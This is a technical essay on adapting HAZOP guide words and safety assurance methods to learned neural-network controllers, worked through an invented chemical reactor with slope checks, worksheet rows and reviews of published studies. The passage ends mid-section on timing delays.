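Of the four standards, the simulated optimum is the closest to the training objective. A simulator can supply a best opening for any state, including states the real plant has never been in, but that opening is best only according to the simulator and the reward, and either may be wrong. At the reactor's optimum of 48%, the temperature takes half an hour to recover, perhaps because the reward heavily penalizes coolant use. A different penalty would change which opening counts as correct.

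If the same simulator also trained the network, the comparison is close to circular. The network and the standard will share any error in the simulator, so the worksheet will show no deviation where both are wrong.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) built a classification around this problem in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They define accuracy as closeness to the optimum, or to the known right answer where there is one. They separately assess whether the output meets its requirement and whether it stays on the safe side of a safety threshold. For the reactor, suppose an opening counts as accurate within 3 percentage points of the 48% optimum and meets the requirement within 10 points, and that the safety threshold is the 40% minimum.

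| Opening sent | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 42% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 39% | No | Yes | No |
| 35% | No | No | No |
| 48%, with a fouled jacket (minimum 49%) | Yes | Yes | No |

An output in the last row is unsafe even though it is exactly what the controller was trained to produce. A team that defined the intended output as the simulated optimum would never find it, because no guide word applies to a command that matches the intended output.

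Smith and colleagues also ask whether the developers had reason to expect the behaviour, and combining this with accuracy gives four "hazard contribution modes".

- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping system correctly locates lane markings, but they are old ones that a road crew has removed, which the training data did not cover.
- **Expected with error.** Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane.
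- **Unexpected and accurate.** An unmanned aircraft has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. It meets another aircraft head-on at short range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right, and turns into its path.
- **Unexpected with error.** A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, a case that testing never included.

The fouled jacket belongs to the expected and accurate mode if the engineers knew about fouling and left it out of the simulator, and to the unexpected and accurate mode if nobody had thought of it. Smith and colleagues expect better training data and objectives to deal with much of the expected behaviour, and rely more on monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms for the unexpected behaviour. They admit that the modes differ little in their effects and that the list is incomplete. They also assume that somebody can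 derive the safety threshold and allocate the right share of it to the component, which is the hardest part of the job, and they leave the method out of scope. In a later survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) concluded that little work had systematically derived safety requirements for learned components.

### Rules that an engineer can read

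Kurd and Kelly later answered this question by changing the network. They thought that black-box tests could never fully justify the claim that a network performs its intended function, so they looked for a network whose function people could read. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) describe a "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN, made of fuzzy rules, which are if-then statements whose conditions can be partly true. Hazard analysis supplies constraints that the network must stay within as it learns.

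A two-rule version for the reactor shows why this helps. (It is only an illustration and much simpler than their design.)

- If the temperature is normal, open the valve to 45%.
- If the temperature is high, open the valve to 60%.

Let "high" be wholly false at 80 °C, wholly true at 92 °C, and proportionately true in between, with "normal" making up the rest. At 84 °C the temperature is one-third high and two-thirds normal, so the output is

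$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 45 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60 = 50\%$$

This is the same command that the opaque network sent, but now the team can see where it came from. The team can also examine each rule as a separate node. If learning lowered the 60% in the second rule to 35%, the valve would open to only 35% at 92 °C, below the one-hour bound of 42%. The team therefore adds a constraint that no rule may command less than 45%. The output is a weighted average of the rules' commands, so it can't fall below 45% either, which keeps the valve above the bound at every temperature up to the trip. The team no longer has to test thousands of states to establish this.

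In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied the approach to a jet engine controller that adapts as the engine wears, and reported results from a simulated engine. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues (2009) later acknowledged in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* that safety engineers cannot practically determine such low-level bounds for controllers with many inputs. With three labels per instrument (low, normal and high), two instruments need nine rules to cover every combination, while the reactor's 20 instruments need $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, which is too many to examine one by one.

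Their other concern was that the right bounds can change in service. An engine normally keeps a margin of 6.6% from surge, a violent instability in the airflow that can destroy it. A margin of 1% might be acceptable to avoid an imminent collision, because the pilot needs maximum thrust. A SCANN's bounds were fixed before it entered service, so they could be wrong under unexpected conditions. Kurd and colleagues proposed a framework that would reassess risk and revise the bounds while the engine was running, but only as a concept. It would create a new difficulty for a HAZOP, because a program would then determine the intended output.

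Readable rules remain a good option for a small controller with two or three inputs, but they do not help a team that already has an ordinary neural network with 20 inputs.

### Requirements for whole runs

Recent assurance work has moved away from judging commands one at a time. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) present AMLAS-RL, a reinforcement learning version of an existing York method for building safety arguments. They argue that a single state-action pair is hard to call safe, because engineers usually want the controller to discover how states and actions should be related. They say analysts should look at sequences of steps instead, and that a controller with full command of a system will have largely the same requirements as the system itself.

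Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in certain unsafe zones. The team used HAZOP while setting the scope and identified about 20 time steps in a zone as the point at which the risk to the cargo becomes substantial. The vehicle must reach its goal with energy to spare on at least 60% of missions, stay in unsafe zones for no more than 20 steps, and collide on no more than 10% of missions. None of these requirements specifies the correct wheel speed at any particular moment.

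The trained vehicle met its three requirements in the developers' 1,000 trials. It succeeded on 60.2% of missions, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and collided on 7.6% of missions. An independent team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of the three requirements. Whether a vehicle meets a requirement on whole runs evidently depends on which runs the testers include. Averages are also a weak check on a limit, since many individual missions could last well over 20 steps in unsafe zones even when the mean is 15.9.

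In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) start from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that searches for unsafe control actions. In STPA, a control action is unsafe if it will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment, so analysts don't need to compare it with an intended value. The team divided a simulated drone's mission into phases and tested the obstacle-avoidance phase in increasing wind. The drone succeeded in 100% of flights in still air, 95% at 4.5 metres per second and 55% at 9. The researchers concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training.

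That conclusion seems generous. They appear to have flown each condition 20 times, so 95% would mean one failure, which is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly a quarter. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres on flights that counted as successes. More importantly for a HAZOP, limits of this kind show where the controller has performed well. Operators can use them to decide when to switch the controller off, but the limits can't serve as the intended output, because the controller's own behaviour determined them.

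### Which standard to adopt

No published trial seems to have compared these standards, so the choice is a matter of judgement. Safe bounds are the best basis for deciding whether an output is dangerous, and requirements on whole runs are a good source of those bounds. The reactor's 40% figure, for example, comes from the requirement of "at least an hour before the trip".

Bounds alone would leave the team little to discuss, and a HAZOP is meant to find operating problems as well as hazards. The team can sensibly keep the old controller, or the operators' records if there was no controller, as a second reference. The worksheet entry for 84 °C would then read "LESS than the old controller by 10 points, within safe bounds". The team can ask why the network cools so gently, learn that it is saving coolant, and decide whether a return to 80 °C in 18 minutes instead of 6 is acceptable. The simulated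 optimum is the weakest of the four as a standard for safety, and a team that has nothing else should at least calculate it with a simulator that was not used in training.

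## What do NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE, AS WELL AS, PART OF and OTHER THAN mean for a network's output?

Once a team has defined the intended output, it can apply the guide words one at a time. Their general meanings carry over easily, but specific interpretations are harder to find. For pipes, these come from decades of practice. Nobody seems to have published any for learned controllers in process plants, and the nearest published interpretations are for an underwater vehicle. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that HAZOP has no systematic method for adapting the guide words to a new domain, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. Primatech denies that any single set of interpretations is correct. Any interpretation below without a cited source is a new proposal derived from the guide word's general meaning.

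The invented reactor needs a few more details. Its feed setpoint is normally 4.2 cubic metres an hour, the heat of reaction is proportional to the feed, and a spring opens the cooling valve fully if its signal disappears. With feed $F$ and valve opening $u$, the temperature then changes by

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 2\left(\frac{F}{4.2} - \frac{u}{45}\right)$$

degrees a minute, which at normal feed is the same formula as before. Except where the command varies with temperature, the times below assume that the network goes on sending the same faulty command.

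### NO

In a conventional loop, NO means that the valve receives no command, for instance because of a broken wire or a failed output card. Engineers have already decided where the valve goes when this happens, so the team knows the consequence. With a network, four conditions could all be taken as "no command", and their effects differ.

| Condition | What reaches the valve | Effect, starting from 80 °C | What would reveal it |
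|---|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | Nothing | The spring opens the valve and the reactor cools at 2.4 °C a minute | A loss-of-signal alarm |
| Frozen last value | The same number every cycle | None, until something else changes | A counter that the program must advance every cycle |
| Invalid number | A value that is not a number | Depends on the receiving equipment | A test with a blank instrument reading |
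| Commanded zero | A valid 0% | The reactor trips after 10 minutes | A search for plant states that produce commands near 0% |

A frozen value is easy to overlook because the plant may run well on it for hours. If the feed then rises by a tenth with the valve stuck at 45%, the reactor warms at 0.2 °C a minute and trips after 100 minutes. A live network with noisy instruments rarely sends the same number twice, so a run of commands identical to the last decimal place is a useful warning, unless the program rounds them.

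An invalid calculation, such as dividing zero by zero, gives a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and nearly all arithmetic that includes a NaN produces another. One blank thermometer reading can spread this way through the network to the valve command. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that rejects commands below 0% or above 100% will let NaN through, while a check that accepts only commands between 0% and 100% will stop it. Because the two checks look equivalent, a team should ask which one the programmer wrote.

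The commanded zero is the condition most closely tied to learning. The value is valid, in range and on time, and training may have taught the controller to prefer it. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes learned valve control in buildings, where the reward function penalises energy use above a target but gives no reward for use below it, because rewarding lower use would encourage the controller to keep a valve closed while the occupants' comfort collapsed. A reward for coolant savings could give a reactor controller the same incentive.

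A zero output can also mean "no change" rather than "shut". In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025), the networks control a simulated polymerisation reactor by outputting changes to the amount of initiator (the chemical that starts the reaction) and to the coolant temperature. A zero from such a network leaves both where they are. If the network failed and sent zeros for an hour, its commands would look like those of a controller with nothing to correct.

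*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies NO to an autonomous underwater vehicle looking for its dock. It combines the guide word with "action" and traces "no action" to missing sensor data. A temporary loss of data can lead to an erratic path, because the current pushes the vehicle about, and a permanent loss can leave it short of energy. The distinction between temporary and permanent losses is useful for all four conditions above. The cause applies less directly to a process plant, where a missing input seldom stops a network's output. The program usually carries on with whatever number is in memory, and the valve receives a normal-looking command based on a reading that no longer reflects the process.

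### MORE and LESS

When a PID loop sends too little cooling, the error usually has a simple pattern. If the engineer set the proportional gain to half the right value, the proportional term will be half what it should be at every temperature, and a test at one temperature will reveal the error. A network can give the right valve opening at 82 °C and one that is 20 points too low at 92 °C. For a learned controller, the team should therefore include the plant state in the deviation, such as "LESS valve opening, at 92 °C, with the feed at maximum".

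The training data can cause such errors. Durkin and colleagues trained one network to imitate 100 simulated runs under PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) with randomly chosen settings, many of them slow. The network learned something like the average behaviour and corrected the polymer concentration sluggishly. On a scale where the worst of the original runs scores 0 and the best scores 100, it averaged 4.7 when the plant had to raise the concentration, compared with 41.4 for the runs it learned from. When the plant had to lower the concentration, the same training method scored 72.6, compared with 52.6 for the original runs. A team that tested only this easier change would have had no reason to record LESS.

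The reward can also favour LESS. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned policy for a simulated stirred reactor chooses a valve opening between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$r = \left(-u^2 - 10^6\,(C - C_{\text{ref}})^2\right) \cdot \frac{e^{5k} - 1}{e^5 - 1}$$

where $C$ is the concentration of the reactant, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is its target, and $k$ runs from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. The $u^2$ term penalises every opening of the valve. It is small, since a fully open valve costs no more than a concentration error of 0.001, but it always pushes towards LESS. The fraction on the right matters more to a HAZOP. A tenth of the way through a run it is about 0.004, and halfway through it is still only 0.08, so an error early in the run costs almost nothing. The designers wanted good steady operation and chose the weighting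 for that purpose. But it means that training does very little to discourage a poor command during start-up, when a reactor may be at its most dangerous. (In this design, a conventional PI controller stands between the learned function and the valve.)

When an optimiser uses a learned model of the plant, errors in the model's sensitivity affect the size of the optimiser's commands. If the model underestimates how strongly the plant responds to a command, the optimiser commands MORE than the plant needs. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) reports a related failure in the control of simulated populations of nerve cells whose sensitivity varied. A network without an estimate of that sensitivity predicted better after 6,000 rounds of training than after 900, but it controlled the most sensitive populations worse. When the network received the estimate as an input, longer training improved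 both prediction and control. A supplier's report of excellent prediction accuracy is therefore weak evidence against MORE or LESS.

Engineers often add a clamp, a fixed limit on the output, which protects the plant but can hide a fault. Suppose a clamp keeps the reactor's valve between 20% and 80%. If the network outputs −40%, the valve goes to 20%, and the time to the trip rises from 10 minutes to 18. But the plant's records show only 20%, a plausible value, so nobody learns that the network's output was impossible. Similarly, outputs of 81% and 300% both appear in the records as 80%. The system should log the raw command as well as the clamped one, and the team should treat long periods at a clamp as a deviation to investigate.

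To look for MORE and LESS before the plant runs, engineers can test the network on many plant states and compare each command with the intended one, but this checks only the states they test. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021) describes a way to cover the states in between by calculating limits that the output stays within for any combination of inputs in given ranges. For the reactor, the ranges might be 90 to 92 °C, with all other readings in their normal bands. If the calculated limits are 44% and 70%, the command meets the one-hour bound, which is 42% at 92 °C. If they are 39% and 70%, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated limits can be wider than the true ones. The engineers then have to divide the ranges and repeat the calculation.

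### REVERSE

A conventional loop has one direction of action. An engineer configures a cooling loop so that a higher temperature gives a wider opening, and that holds over the whole range. If somebody configures it the wrong way round, the valve moves the wrong way from the first minute and the commissioning staff soon notice. (Control engineers call a loop "reverse-acting" if its output falls as the measurement rises. This is usually the right setting for a steam heater and has nothing to do with the guide word.)

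A network has no such setting. Its command can rise with temperature almost everywhere and fall in one region. For a learned controller, REVERSE should therefore include any region where the command moves the wrong way as the plant changes. To test for this, the team needs the local slope of the valve command against temperature,

$$s = \frac{u(T + \Delta T,\, z) - u(T,\, z)}{\Delta T}$$

where $z$ stands for the network's other 19 readings, all held constant. For a cooling valve, $s$ should be positive, or zero where the valve has reached a limit. Suppose that on a hot day the network sends 62% at 86 °C and 55% at 88 °C. The slope is

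$$s = \frac{55 - 62}{88 - 86} = -3.5 \text{ points per degree}$$

so the valve closes as the reactor heats up.

The slope at one point doesn't describe the rest of the range, so the team calculates slopes at a grid of points. The small grid below covers three outdoor temperatures. The network takes outdoor temperature as an input, although it should hardly matter because the reactor's coolant comes from a chiller.

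| Outdoor temperature | 80 °C | 82 °C | 84 °C | 86 °C | 88 °C | 90 °C | Slopes, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 45% | 46% | 49% | 53% | 57% | 61% | +0.5, +1.5, +2, +2, +2 |
| 20 °C | 45% | 47% | 50% | 54% | 58% | 62% | +1, +1.5, +2, +2, +2 |
| 35 °C | 45% | 50% | 56% | 62% | 55% | 48% | +2.5, +3, +3, **−3.5, −3.5** |

Two of the 15 slopes are negative. All 18 commands are well above the safe minimum. At 90 °C that minimum is about 41%, and the command of 48% still cools the reactor slightly. A team that checked only the values would pass all 18 commands.

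The danger lies just beyond the grid. If the command keeps falling at the same slope, it drops below 45% at 90.9 °C. Above that temperature the reactor warms, which closes the valve further, which warms the reactor faster:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{2 \times 3.5}{45}\,(T - 90.9)$$

An upset that takes the reactor to 92 °C leads to a trip about 13 minutes later, with the valve down to 13%. The command crosses the safe bound only above about 91.7 °C, so the slope test gives a warning several degrees below that.

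There is fairly good evidence that learned systems get directions wrong, although most of it concerns models rather than controllers. In 2003, Turner and Guiver gave ten reasons never to use neural networks in plant control in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*. One was "gain inversion", in which a network model has the wrong sign for the effect of a valve, so a controller relying on it closes valves that should open. Both men worked for Aspentech, a software company that was selling a rival method. Their blanket rejection has held up poorly, but the point about signs doesn't depend on their commercial interest.

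A model can learn the wrong sign for an effect from ordinary plant records. While a controller is running a cooling system, open valves and high temperatures occur together because the controller opens the valves when it gets hot. A model that learns only this association will treat an open valve as an indication of heat, or even as its cause. *From Data to Valves* found this on some of its building units, where a model that looked up past records reproduced "hot room, open valve" instead of the valve's real effect. On most units, the same approach predicted that the valve had no effect.

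Durkin and colleagues found that two learned cost models for their reactor often disagreed about whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. The ordinary network predicted costs almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). The other, whose shape is constrained, predicted them less well ($R^2 = 0.73$) but gave better control. They report that the constrained model consistently suggested cooler coolant and that its gradient was consistently negative. But their update rule subtracts the gradient, so a negative gradient should make the coolant warmer. The plot may use a different convention. Either way, signs are easy to confuse, so the team should test the direction of the final command to the valve.

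### How far the slope test can go

A grid can miss a dip that falls between two points. It also can't cover all the inputs, since six values for each of 20 instruments would make $6^{20}$ combinations, or nearly four million billion. Some combinations could never occur, such as a reactor heating up by 10 degrees while the water leaving its jacket stays at the same temperature. The team should therefore concentrate on the instruments that matter most and repeat the test along recorded or simulated upsets, in which all the readings change together. A slope that is negative only when the other readings are held artificially constant may not be a fault.

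The slope must also keep its sign. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which concerns industrial compressed air, measures each input's influence by averaging the absolute value of its slope over many states. This is a reasonable way to rank inputs, but slopes of +3.5 and −3.5 give the same result, so a supplier's chart of "input importance" made this way cannot rule out REVERSE.

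Several methods can check whole regions of inputs. Many networks are made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, so these networks divide the input space into flat-sided regions, each with a constant slope. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) goes through these regions, checks the sign of the slope in each, and reports where it changes. *RecurJac* (2018) instead calculates a lower and an upper limit for every slope throughout a neighbourhood of inputs. If the lower limit for temperature is above zero, there is no dip anywhere in that neighbourhood, however narrow. If the limits have opposite signs, the check is inconclusive. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) used tighter limits and confirmed a consistent direction in more cases than RecurJac. Its trial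 varied one input at a time in a network that predicts people's income, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would handle a 20-instrument controller.

It is better to make the fault impossible. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) sets out two ways to make a learned function monotone, meaning that it only ever rises (or only ever falls) with a given input. Designers can add a penalty for wrong slopes during training, or they can build the network so that a wrong slope cannot occur. Turner and Guiver's objection to the penalty is that it checks only a tiny sample of the possible inputs, so it guarantees nothing in between. Their own network takes the second route. One of its building blocks is the curve

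$$y = \log(\cosh x) + 1.1x$$

whose slope is $\tanh x + 1.1$. Since $\tanh x$ always lies between −1 and 1, the slope always lies between 0.1 and 2.1 and never changes sign, whatever the data.

Designers have applied the same idea to controllers. *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* (2022) uses networks whose output is zero when the error is zero and always rises with the error, so a larger error never gives a smaller correction. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) extends this to several inputs and obtains a stability guarantee that does not depend on the training algorithm. When a team applies REVERSE to such a design, the team's question is whether the programmers implemented it correctly. The design does not rule out LESS, because a command can rise with temperature and still be far too small.

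Both the test and the remedy assume that somebody knows the right direction. Control theorists call the sign of a plant's response its "control direction". *Funnel control* (2023), a survey, explains that a controller without this information has to try both directions to find it, which nobody would want on a reactor. The right direction for the coolant valve is clear, because more coolant always cools. The feed is less clear, because cold feed cools the vessel at first, then heats it once it reacts. A team should decide which effect it is concerned with before it calls a feed command reversed.

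Knowing the direction can also simplify the analysis of consequences. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies systems in which a higher starting state or a higher input never gives a lower result, and anything above an unsafe state is also unsafe, as with a temperature limit. Under those conditions, checking the worst corners of a range covers everything inside it, and the method certified a simulated network of oscillators with 13,659 states. The simple reactor meets both conditions if its feed is held constant and the team counts valve closure as the input. One run from the hottest start with the smallest valve opening therefore covers all the milder cases.

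### AS WELL AS

For a learned controller, AS WELL AS means that the intended command arrives together with an unintended change in another output. A network with two outputs can produce this extra move by itself, because both commands usually come from the same internal layers. A single PID loop has only one output, so an extra move has to come from a spurious signal or from a second loop that reacts to the first.

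Suppose the reactor has drifted up to 84 °C. The network opens the cooling valve to 50%, which is acceptable, and at the same time raises the feed setpoint by 10%, from 4.2 to 4.62 cubic metres an hour. The extra heat cancels nearly all of the extra cooling:

$$2\left(1.1 - \frac{50}{45}\right) = -0.02 \text{ °C a minute}$$

Returning to 80 °C now takes three hours instead of 18 minutes, and any small disturbance in the meantime could make the temperature rise. Each command would pass its own limit check. If operators used to increase production on the same afternoons that the reactor ran warm, the network may have learned to make the two moves together. A reward for throughput could also teach it to do this.

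The check also uses the slope. The team raises the temperature input, holds the others constant, and watches the feed command as well as the valve. Twenty inputs and two outputs give 40 slopes at each plant state, and the process engineers can mark which should be positive, negative or close to zero. They would presumably want the slope of feed against temperature to be zero or negative. RecurJac's limits apply to each slope, so the team can extend the check from single states to regions.

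Some outputs are supposed to move together. In *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation of liquid cooling in data centres, the network divides the coolant among groups of computers. A separate branch of the network forces the valve commands to add up to 1, so a larger share for one valve leaves less for the others. The whole set of valves is the unit to examine, because a team that treated each valve as a separate node would record AS WELL AS for every normal move.

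### PART OF

Many control tasks need two coordinated moves, and PART OF means that only one of them happens. The learned controller in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), for example, sets both the jacket temperature and the inlet flow of a reactor based on its product concentration, temperature and volume. In a conventional plant, the usual causes of PART OF are a failed output or a loop that an operator has left in manual. With a network, both output channels can work correctly while the network commands only one of the moves.

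To raise production by 20%, the hypothetical reactor needs 5.04 cubic metres of feed an hour and a coolant valve opening of 54%. If only the feed command changes, the reactor warms at 0.4 °C a minute and trips after 50 minutes. If only the valve command changes, the reactor cools at the same rate, and unreacted feed may build up in the cold vessel and react later. A penalty on coolant use with no matching penalty on feed would favour changing only the feed, which is the more dangerous of the two errors.

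Clamps can cause PART OF even when the network's outputs are correct. Suppose an engineer temporarily limits the valve to 50% but does not limit the feed. The network sends a feed command of 5.04 cubic metres an hour and a valve command of 54%. The plant receives the same feed command but only 50% for the valve, and the reactor trips in a little under two hours. The limit would have been harmless at normal production. It would be safer to also limit the feed to what the available cooling can handle, so that the two commands remain compatible.

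Qi and colleagues also apply PART OF to the underwater vehicle's data flow. They list "part of action", with corrupted sensor data as the cause and an erratic trajectory as the hazard. This is closer to an incomplete message than to half of a coordinated move, so the interpretation for the reactor goes beyond theirs.

If both moves happen in the wrong proportion, Primatech advises changing the parameter. It treats an incorrect ratio of materials as a deviation of the ratio, and allows MORE or LESS if the direction matters. A 20% increase in feed with only 5% more cooling is therefore LESS cooling per unit of feed. Engineers can look for either fault by requesting production changes in a simulator, plotting the two commands against each other, and checking where the points leave the intended line.

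### OTHER THAN

OTHER THAN prompts the team to ask whether a command would be right for some other state of the plant or some other objective. This question is useful even for a single number such as a valve position, where the guide word can seem redundant because any wrong value is also too high or too low. In a conventional system, it helps the team find mix-ups such as the wrong recipe or a setpoint meant for another product. With a learned controller, the team should also consider whether the network can distinguish the actual situation from the one the command would suit.

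The reactor can be at 70 °C during both a normal startup and a restart after a stoppage. In a normal startup, the cooling valve should be shut so that the contents can warm. In a restart with a large amount of unreacted feed in the vessel, the valve should be open before the reaction picks up. No instrument measures unreacted feed. If all 20 readings are the same in both cases, the network sends the same command. If that command is 0%, the restart ends in a trip after 15 minutes, or sooner because of the accumulated feed.

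*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) analyses this problem in systems where language models judge whether typed commands to industrial equipment are safe. If identical inputs require opposite answers, the input can't determine the decision, and a better model won't help. The paper proposes an audit that also applies to the reactor. The team looks for pairs of plant states that need different answers and compares what the controller receives in each state. It then adds the missing information to the input and swaps it between the states to check that the answers change with it. For the reactor, the added input might be a start-up or restart flag, or a running estimate of unreacted feed.

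Durkin and colleagues' polymerisation reactor has such a gap. Its networks receive the monomer and polymer concentrations and the temperature, but not the concentrations of initiator or of the reactive radicals it produces. The reactor runs at 350 to 355 K, and runaway begins at about 365 K, depending on how much monomer and initiator are present. The safe margin therefore depends partly on the initiator concentration, which the networks don't receive. A sequence of past measurements might let a network partly infer that concentration, as the integral term of a PID loop does in a small way.

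The imitating network did poorly on this reactor, but networks that also learned from the reward averaged 92 in simulation, on the scale where the best original run scores 100. A hidden state is therefore not always disastrous, but it is a reason to list the neighbouring situations. The IEC warns that most documented design intents cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions, so they omit most of the situations that belong on the list: start-up, restart, cleaning, and operation with an instrument out of service. Changes of objective also belong there, because a network trained when coolant was expensive will keep saving it after the price falls.

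### The seven words and a worksheet row

| Guide word | In a conventional loop | For a learned controller's output | Main check | Nearest published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No command arrives | A missing signal, a frozen value, an invalid number or a commanded zero | Inject each fault; search for commands near zero | "No action" in Qi and colleagues |
| MORE | Command too high, usually in a regular pattern | Command too high in particular plant states, perhaps behind a clamp | Log raw commands; calculate output limits by region | None found for commands |
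| LESS | Command too low, usually in a regular pattern | Command too low in particular plant states, perhaps behind a clamp | As for MORE | Sluggish imitation in Durkin and colleagues |
| REVERSE | Wrong direction of action everywhere | The command moves the wrong way in at least one region | A grid of local slopes, then slope limits by region | Gain inversion in Turner and Guiver |
| AS WELL AS | A spurious signal, or a second loop reacts | An unintended move on another output | Slopes of every output against each input | None found |
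| PART OF | One of several outputs fails | One of two coordinated moves is missing | Plot the outputs against each other in simulated changes | "Part of action" in Qi and colleagues, in a narrower sense |
| OTHER THAN | Wrong recipe or wrong setpoint | A command suited to another plant state or objective | Compare the inputs for states that need different commands | *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* |

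The worksheet row below records the negative slope. It is set vertically to fit the page, with the node and its design intent added at the top. The 90 °C alarm is also invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Cooling-valve command from the network, weights version 7 |
| Design intent | With other readings unchanged, the valve never closes as the reactor gets hotter |
| Guide word | REVERSE |
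| Element | Response of the valve command to reactor temperature |
| Deviation | The command falls from 62% to 55% as the reactor warms from 86 to 88 °C, with 35 °C outdoors (slope −3.5 points per degree) |
| Possible causes | Few training records of a hot reactor in hot weather; a learned association between the weather and the valve |
| Consequences | If the trend continues, cooling falls below the heat of reaction above 90.9 °C; from 92 °C the reactor trips in about 13 minutes and the plant loses production |
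| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm at 90 °C, with an operator response; independent trip at 100 °C |
| Comments | All 18 commands in the grid are within safe bounds, so output limits would not detect this |
| Actions | Control engineer: extend the grid to 98 °C in half-degree steps and calculate slope limits between the points. Plant manager: keep the network off the valve above 30 °C outdoors until a corrected version passes the same test |

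## What do EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER mean for a learned controller?

A command can have the right value and still reach the plant at the wrong moment. EARLY and LATE describe errors in clock time, while BEFORE and AFTER describe errors in sequence, and a command can have either kind of error without the other. If the example reactor should start up at 06:00 but starts at 07:00 with every step in the right order, the team records LATE. If it starts at 06:00 but the feed rises before the coolant is flowing, the team records BEFORE.

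The reactor has no timetable for most of the day, so the team has to define the intended time, as it did with the intended value. The simplest way is to tie it to an event, for example "the valve opens within 30 seconds of the reactor passing 80 °C".

### LATE: from the thermometer to the coolant

The network sends a pair of commands every 10 seconds, and a program that monitored only those commands would report them all as on time. The delay that affects the reactor is longer. It runs from a change in temperature to the resulting change in cooling, and it builds up in stages. The figures below are invented.

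| Stage | Delay | What could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer, in its metal sleeve | 40 s | A deposit on the sleeve |
| Filter that smooths the reading | 30 s | An engineer increases the smoothing to quiet a noisy signal |
| Data transfer to the network | 10 s | A backlog on a server |
| Wait for the next cycle, and computation | 10 s | An overloaded processor |
| Valve travel | 20 s | A sticking valve |
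| Coolant and vessel wall | 40 s | A fouled jacket |
| **Total** | **150 s** | |

The network's arithmetic adds almost no delay, because it does the same few thousand multiplications every cycle and these take a tiny fraction of a second. An optimiser that searches a learned model is more of a concern. It may have to try many more settings during an upset than in steady running, and would then be slowest when a new command is most urgent. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, Alves Neto (2026) advises designers of fast control loops to keep computing time well below the interval between commands.

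*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) divides delay into observation, inference and execution, and notes that only the total matters for choosing a command. This is consistent with experiments on four simulated tasks in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), where delaying the readings by up to 20 steps did about as much harm as delaying the commands. A HAZOP team still needs a separate row for each kind of delay, because a dirty thermometer sleeve and a server backlog have different causes and are fixed by different people.

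### What two minutes cost

Suppose a server backlog adds two minutes to the total. The cost depends on what the reactor is doing at the time.

In the simplest case, the cooling valve is shut and should reopen at 80 °C. The reactor warms at 2 °C a minute while the valve is shut, so if the valve reopens two minutes late, the reactor reaches 84 °C, which is a nuisance. If the valve should have reopened at 96 °C, the same delay takes the reactor to its trip temperature of 100 °C.

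The other case is continuous control, where the delay affects every correction. If the temperature is swinging up and down, a correction that comes half a swing late pushes in the same direction as the swing and makes it bigger. Control engineers count a full swing as 360 degrees and express lateness as phase lag. At one particular period, a swing that has gone once round the loop comes back at exactly its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can take at that period before its corrections start to sustain the swing. Say that the period is 20 minutes and the margin is 45 degrees. A two-minute delay adds

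$$360 \times \frac{2}{20} = 36 \text{ degrees}$$

of lag, which leaves a margin of 9 degrees. The swings still die out, but slowly, and another half-minute of delay would use up what remains.

For a PID loop on a plant as simple as this one, a single margin covers the whole operating range. For a network it holds only near one operating point, because it depends on how steeply the valve command rises with temperature there. This is the local slope $s$ that the team calculates for REVERSE. In the reactor's simple formula, the critical period is

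$$P = \frac{45\pi}{s} \text{ minutes}$$

and, if we treat every stage of the delay as a pure time shift, a total delay of $D$ minutes leaves a margin of $90 - 360D/P$ degrees. The slopes in this table are also invented.

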